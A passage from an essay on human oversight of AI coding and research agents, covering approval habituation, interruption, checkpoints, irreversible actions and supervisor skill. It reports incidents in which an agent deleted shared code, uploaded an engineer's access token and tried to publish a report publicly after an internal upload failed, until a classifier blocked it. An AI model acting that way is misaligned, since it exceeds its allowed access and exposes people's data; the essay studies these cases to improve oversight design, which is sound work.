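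According to Anthropic, 62% of users had already switched the checks off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A safeguard that interrupts people dozens of times a day can therefore protect them less than one that interrupts less often, and it also leaves a record that they consented to everything.

### Approval over months

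Each prompt covers a single command and often appears in the middle of other work. Code review is more deliberate, with a programmer examining a finished set of changes before accepting it into a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code in open-source projects through 11,429 reviews over seven months.

As reviewers gained experience, they approved more and commented less. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The code changes stayed about the same size. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

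Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality and accept that the agents may have improved. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which is some evidence against better agents as the explanation. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, though, so the two effects are hard to separate.

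Even the most experienced reviewers approved fewer than half the time, far below the 97% approval rate for permission requests. Users of Claude Code also respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of them but only 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how many errors people catch, but it does show that they read plans and expect to have a say. A plan arrives once and describes in ordinary language what the person wanted done, whereas a permission request may follow dozens of others in the same afternoon and consist of a line of code.

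### Interrupting instead of approving

People can also let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found experienced users moving toward this approach. According to Blockchain News, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. It also reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

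Experienced users may have replaced a poor form of supervision with a better one, because they now choose when to pay attention. But the interruption rate might rise even if people were no more watchful, because an agent that never asks for approval does more in each turn, and interrupting it is the only way to object before it finishes. These figures also don't show how many interruptions came in time, or how many mistakes passed without one.

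The machine can also start the handover. In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the person. That person may have been doing something else for an hour, and now has to judge a session in which the agent has repeatedly tried actions it shouldn't have.

Some people who tried Magentic-UI found it easy to return to a task because the system kept a summary of its actions. Others could not work out what it had done, and two suggested a summary of each task's current status. Someone taking over would need to know at least what the agent has finished, what it was about to do, why it stopped and which of its actions are irreversible.

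### Why a research run allows more time

Unlike a pilot in a dive, a scientist can often pause a research run, even overnight, while she decides what to do, and return to it in the same state. She can also rewind if the system has saved checkpoints. For example, if an agent makes a mistake two hours into a ten-hour run and she finds it only at the end, a checkpoint from just before the mistake limits the loss to eight hours of computing. DiscoveryAgent's developers did something similar when they restored an earlier round after the leak of test data.

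This relaxes the last link of the intervention chain, because people can still step in after a mistake, as long as they do so before the first step that can't be undone. It also suggests asking for approval at the steps that can't be undone. Suppose a run has 300 commands, of which four send something out of the workspace or destroy the only copy of something. Reviewing all 300 for a minute each would take five hours, while reviewing only those four would take four minutes. Reviewers might also stay attentive for four requests, judging by how quickly Anthropic's testers lost attention.

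Rewinding also has drawbacks. When a user of Cocoa changes a step, the agent's new steps replace the old ones, but some participants wanted to keep the old ones because they still had a use for the results. A good undo feature therefore keeps the abandoned version too. The scientist must also know which checkpoints were saved before the mistake, because later ones contain it.

### What nobody can take back

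Some steps in research are like the emails with the wrong date, in that the only remedy is a further action.

- Published results: a journal can retract a paper, but other people may already have built experiments or treatments on it.
- Deleted data: a checkpoint helps only if it includes the data. Some data, such as recordings of an eclipse, cannot be collected again.
- Laboratory work on physical samples: restoring the software does not bring back a used-up tissue sample or cells that have died.
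- Actions on outside systems: the agent may have sent a message, bought something, changed a shared database or revealed a password. The owner can replace the password but cannot know who copied it.

People also find it hard to unlearn what they have seen. Developers can restore an agent to a state from before it saw the test data, but a scientist who has seen the test results will remember them when she chooses the next method.

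Anthropic lists past incidents in which its agent deleted shared versions of code after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In a later case, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish the report on a public site, but a classifier blocked the attempt.

Labelling actions by type identifies only some of these cases, because whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public one may permanently expose a secret. A command that discards recent changes is harmless if the user has saved them elsewhere. Anthropic's classifier now takes into account where code is being sent and whether there is unsaved work.

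Designers can also make more actions reversible. An agent can work on a copy of the data, move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, and leave emails as drafts. In the first example, the 400 emails with the wrong date would then have been drafts, and the scientist could have corrected them even if it had taken all morning to notice the mistake.

### Whether the person can do the work

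The four acts of handover require different amounts of skill. Almost anyone can stop an agent. Undoing its work requires recognising a good earlier state, and correcting it requires knowing what is wrong and what would be right. Taking over requires the ability to do all the remaining work. A display can help with the first three by showing what happened, but if the remaining work is a statistical analysis, a display cannot teach someone enough statistics in time to finish it.

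Magentic-UI limits what a user can take over, because the agent's user is defined as someone who can operate the browser but cannot write or run code. If the agent gets stuck on a web form, the user can fill it in, but if it gets stuck on a program, she can only offer advice within the system. One participant pointed out that even reading the code could overwhelm people without a background in computer science.

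Skill also fades, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and presumably some of them used to write code by hand in those hours. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 sessions, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Even if they can, they may not be able to continue that work without the agent, as a supervisor needs to when the agent fails.

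Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who generally wanted to keep high-level reasoning and synthesis for themselves. One said that ideas came from reading and tinkering, so the process was as helpful as the result. Assigning some steps to people might keep them in practice as well as in control, although a one-week trial is too short to show this.

Before delegating work to an agent, a laboratory can check for this problem by asking who would finish the work if the agent stopped halfway. If nobody could, the supervisor can still stop or rewind the agent, but the plan should not count on her taking over. If the run can wait, she has time to find help, for example by leaving a paused analysis until Monday and asking a statistician. Thawed cells will not keep that long, so the agent should start a step like thawing them only when someone who can finish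 the work by hand is in the building.
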